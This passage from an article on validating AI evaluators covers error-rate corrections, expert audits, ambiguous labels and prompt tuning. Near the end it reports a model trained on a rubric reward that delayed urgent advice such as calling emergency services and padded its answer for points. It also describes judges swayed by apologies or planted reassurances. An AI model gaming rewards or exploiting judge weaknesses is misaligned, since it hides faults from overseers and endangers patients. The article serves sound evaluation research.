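√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J

Here n is the number of new outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and faulty outputs used to measure the evaluator's error rates. With 1,000 new outputs and the original 70 sound and 30 faulty ones, the standard error is 4.6 points. After an adjustment for small samples, the 95 percent interval runs from about 5 to 25 percent. Grading more new outputs would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the original 100 outputs.

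The experts could instead have labelled 100 of the new system's outputs directly, which would give a standard error of 3.7 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected AI evaluator does better than the same number of human labels used directly. With a large calibration sample and unlimited AI verdicts, the condition is

θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ) × spec(1 − spec) + θ × sens(1 − sens)] / J²

The evaluator in the example meets this condition only if the true failure rate is between 27 and 57 percent. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85.4 percent for the correction to perform better at even one failure rate, and about 95 percent for it to perform better when 6 or 7 percent of outputs are faulty.

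Real evaluators often fail to meet this condition. Lee and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none met it. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, which they consider an easier task. The comparison doesn't account for one advantage of the correction: a team can reuse the same expert labels for each new system. But reusing them saves money only if the error rates stay the same.

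### When the error rates change

Lee and colleagues show that their estimate remains unbiased when the new outputs have a different failure rate from the calibration sample, but only if the evaluator still catches the same share of faulty outputs and passes the same share of sound ones.

A new kind of domain failure breaks that assumption. Suppose another 10 percent of the new system's outputs leave out a medicine, and the evaluator treats these like sound outputs. It still flags 20 percent of all outputs, and the corrected estimate is still 16 percent, but the true failure rate is 26 percent. That is outside the confidence interval, and a larger calibration sample from the old system would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

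A judge's error rates can also change without a new kind of fault appearing. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of three judges of web agents. The judges recognised 84 to 88 percent of successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18 to 48 percent in the longest third. They would therefore underrate an agent that takes more steps to succeed.

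Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Two AI judges graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions that had an answer key. The table gives Gemma's accuracy lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
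| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Judge's verdicts combined with labelled answers from each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the comparison much worse, and the true value fell well outside the confidence intervals. The judges were much better at grading Qwen (J of 0.38 and 0.53) than Gemma (0.09 and 0.18). The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and a model's own. Using labelled answers from each model gave estimates with the right sign, but they were still too high.

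Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. A large difference is a clear warning against using a shared correction, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On math questions, the differences were small enough to be due to chance and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind.

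Lee and colleagues also describe a version that measures error rates separately for groups of outputs, such as short and long responses. This helps when the relevant feature is known, but it needs many labels. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the judge's errors depended on the combination of run length, task type and tool use, with 48 combinations in all. Even 4,800 labels covered only about 80 percent of the runs adequately, and the average error was 7.7 points.

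### Combining expert and AI labels

In a more dependable design, the AI evaluator grades every new output and experts label a random sample of them. The difference between the expert and AI labels in that sample is used to correct the AI's average. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this does not assume that old error rates still apply. If the new system omits medicines in 10 percent of its outputs, about 12 of every 120 that the experts read will have that fault.

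*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives a formula for how many expert labels this takes. If n* expert labels alone would give the desired precision, and the AI evaluator grades N outputs, the required number of expert labels n satisfies

1/n* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n

R² is the share of the variation in the experts' labels that the AI ratings predict. If R² is 0.70, a study with 2,000 AI ratings needs 65 expert labels to match the precision of 200 expert labels alone. With unlimited AI ratings, it would still need 60.

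The evaluator in the hypothetical study would save fewer labels, especially when faults are rare:

| Faulty outputs | κ | R² | Expert labels needed to match 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.51 | 104 |
| 16% | 0.65 | 0.43 | 120 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.23 | 159 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 190 |

For this use, κ is a reasonable guide because a higher κ generally means fewer expert labels are needed. If κ drops on the new system, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

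Experts can also label more of the types of output on which the evaluator is less reliable, provided the analysis weights the labels accordingly. The gain is usually modest. In one of the paper's examples, where R² is 0.8 for half of the outputs and 0.3 for the rest, this approach needs 94 expert labels, compared with about 101 when both halves are sampled at the same rate.

Ameur and colleagues tested a similar design on four partly simulated agents. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. With random expert audits, the largest bias was under 0.3 points.

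They also warn against checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as an interval looks decisive. When they recalculated ordinary 95 percent intervals after each of 3,000 runs, the intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5 percent of simulations. Intervals designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5 percent, but they were wider.

### Failure rates when some labels are debatable

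All these methods assume that every output has a right label. Nakamura and colleagues propose estimating a rate without that assumption. They count the clear cases as labelled, then calculate the rate twice, counting all the ambiguous cases once as passes and once as fails.

In the hypothetical study, suppose the 20 outputs that split the experts are the ambiguous ones. The panel failed 20 of the other 80, so the failure rate is between 20 and 40 percent, depending on how many ambiguous outputs count as failures. The AI evaluator also failed 20 of those 80, so the bounds from its verdicts are the same, although it disagreed with the panel on 12 outputs overall. Another system with bounds of 45 to 60 percent would be worse regardless of how the ambiguous outputs were judged.

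Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among several language models to estimate which items in a large collection are ambiguous, then correct the estimate by having people check a random subset. Suppose the models disagree on 300 of 2,000 outputs, and reviewers check a random 200. If the models disagree on 30 of these but the reviewers judge 36 to be ambiguous, each of the six extra cases represents ten outputs in the full collection. The corrected total is 360, or 18% of the outputs, so the bounds are 18 percentage points wide.

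A vague rubric can make the bounds too wide to be useful. In the emotive rhetoric task, pairs of coders agreed on only 53 percent of texts, so the three coders must have disagreed on 70 of the 100 texts. Treating all 70 as ambiguous would put the bounds 70 points apart.

The basic method also assumes that the labels on clear items are correct, although Nakamura and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix. If every model overlooks a missing medicine, that output counts as a clear pass. Reviewers who check only for ambiguity would leave the error in place, and both bounds would be too low.

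### Screening single outputs

None of these corrections can show whether an individual output is faulty. At a failure rate of 16 percent, the evaluator in the example passes 800 of 1,000 summaries, and 32 of those are faulty. A hospital may know that about 4 percent of the passed summaries have a fault without knowing which ones they are.

The hospital should therefore decide in advance what share of the passed summaries can be faulty. If the limit is 1 percent, the evaluator needs a sensitivity of at least 95 percent at its present specificity. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would require it to catch all of 59 faulty summaries, and finding that many would take a random sample of about 370. If it missed one, the test would have to be larger. A sensitivity of 80 percent, measured on 30 faulty summaries, falls far short of this standard regardless of κ.

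The evaluator may still be useful for deciding which summaries an expert reads first, as long as experts also read a random sample of the ones it passes.

### Prompts tuned to the validation labels

An agreement figure can be too high if researchers tested the evaluator on the same items they used to improve it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) is an unusually open example. The tracker uses a language model to classify reports of harm involving AI. Two reviewers classified ten incidents under five schemes and then agreed on reference labels. With the original prompt, four of eight models had a negative weighted κ when assigning EU AI Act risk levels.

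The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning, especially where the models disagreed with the reference labels, and suggest five clarifications to the prompt. They tested each clarification separately and then all five together on the same ten incidents. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on all five schemes.

MIT did not hold back any incidents to test the revised prompt. It limits its claim to the ten pilot incidents and plans to hold back some incidents in future. Until then, the result shows only that the revised prompt fits those ten, and we don't know whether it would do as well on others.

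Even picking the best of several equally good prompts would inflate the result. If six prompts each classify 60 percent of incidents correctly and make independent errors, the best score on ten incidents will average 7.9. Real prompts share many errors, which reduces the inflation, but rewriting a prompt to fix particular mistakes increases it.

Researchers often tune an AI evaluator to agree with human graders. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) changed the grader's prompts and settings where its marks differed from human ones. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which compares human and AI reasoning on detective cases, tried several grading prompts and used the one whose grades were close enough to those of five human markers. Such tuning is sensible, but the agreement that matters is on items not used for tuning. If the hypothetical study used 50 of its outputs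 for tuning and 50 for testing, the interval around a κ of 0.71 would be about ±0.21.

### Superficial features

An evaluator can also agree with experts for the wrong reason. Suppose half of a set of chatbot answers are safe, and 80 percent of the safe answers but 10 percent of the unsafe ones contain an apology. A program that labels an answer safe whenever it contains an apology would have a κ of 0.70 against perfect labels. Its agreement would fall sharply on a system that apologises and then answers the harmful question.

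In *Safer or Luckier*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models for this weakness. They showed each judge an answer and an otherwise identical copy that began with an apology, and asked which was safer. The right verdict was a tie. Most judges preferred the apologetic copy, and GPT-4 Turbo did so in nearly every comparison.

The effect was smaller in a more realistic test with answers from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the answers changed it by up to 29. Judges that agreed more with people were not consistently more robust. All 11 models are old, so these effect sizes may not apply to current evaluators, but the test is easy to repeat.

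A team could test the AI evaluator without new expert labels by adding "All current medicines have been reviewed" to summaries that leave out a medicine and counting how many verdicts change from fail to pass.

### Choosing and training systems by the evaluator's scores

High agreement is least reassuring when developers use the scores to improve a system. Each round of selection favors outputs that the evaluator scores highly, including those with faults it cannot detect. The validation sample came from the system before these changes, so it may contain few such faults.

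Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence in medical answers by 24.7 points when graded by one AI judge, but by only 13.1 points when graded by a judge from a different model family. The prompt also lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points. In another study they cite, developers trained a model with a reward that added up rubric items. The model could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points by adding other advice. Its answers became less appropriate on physicians' criteria that were not used in training.

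For this use, Abou Mrad and colleagues want evidence that does not depend on the judge. Assessors should compare outputs from the new and old versions, without knowing which is which, on cases not used in development. The amount of evidence should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, how many patients it could reach, and how quickly the developers could reverse the change. For high-risk uses, Abou Mrad and colleagues would treat systems trained on a judge's scores as experimental until an independent study in real use supports them.

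The test cases must also stay separate from later development. A team that revises the system after seeing the results and tests it again on the same cases is tuning the system to those cases, even if experts do all the grading.
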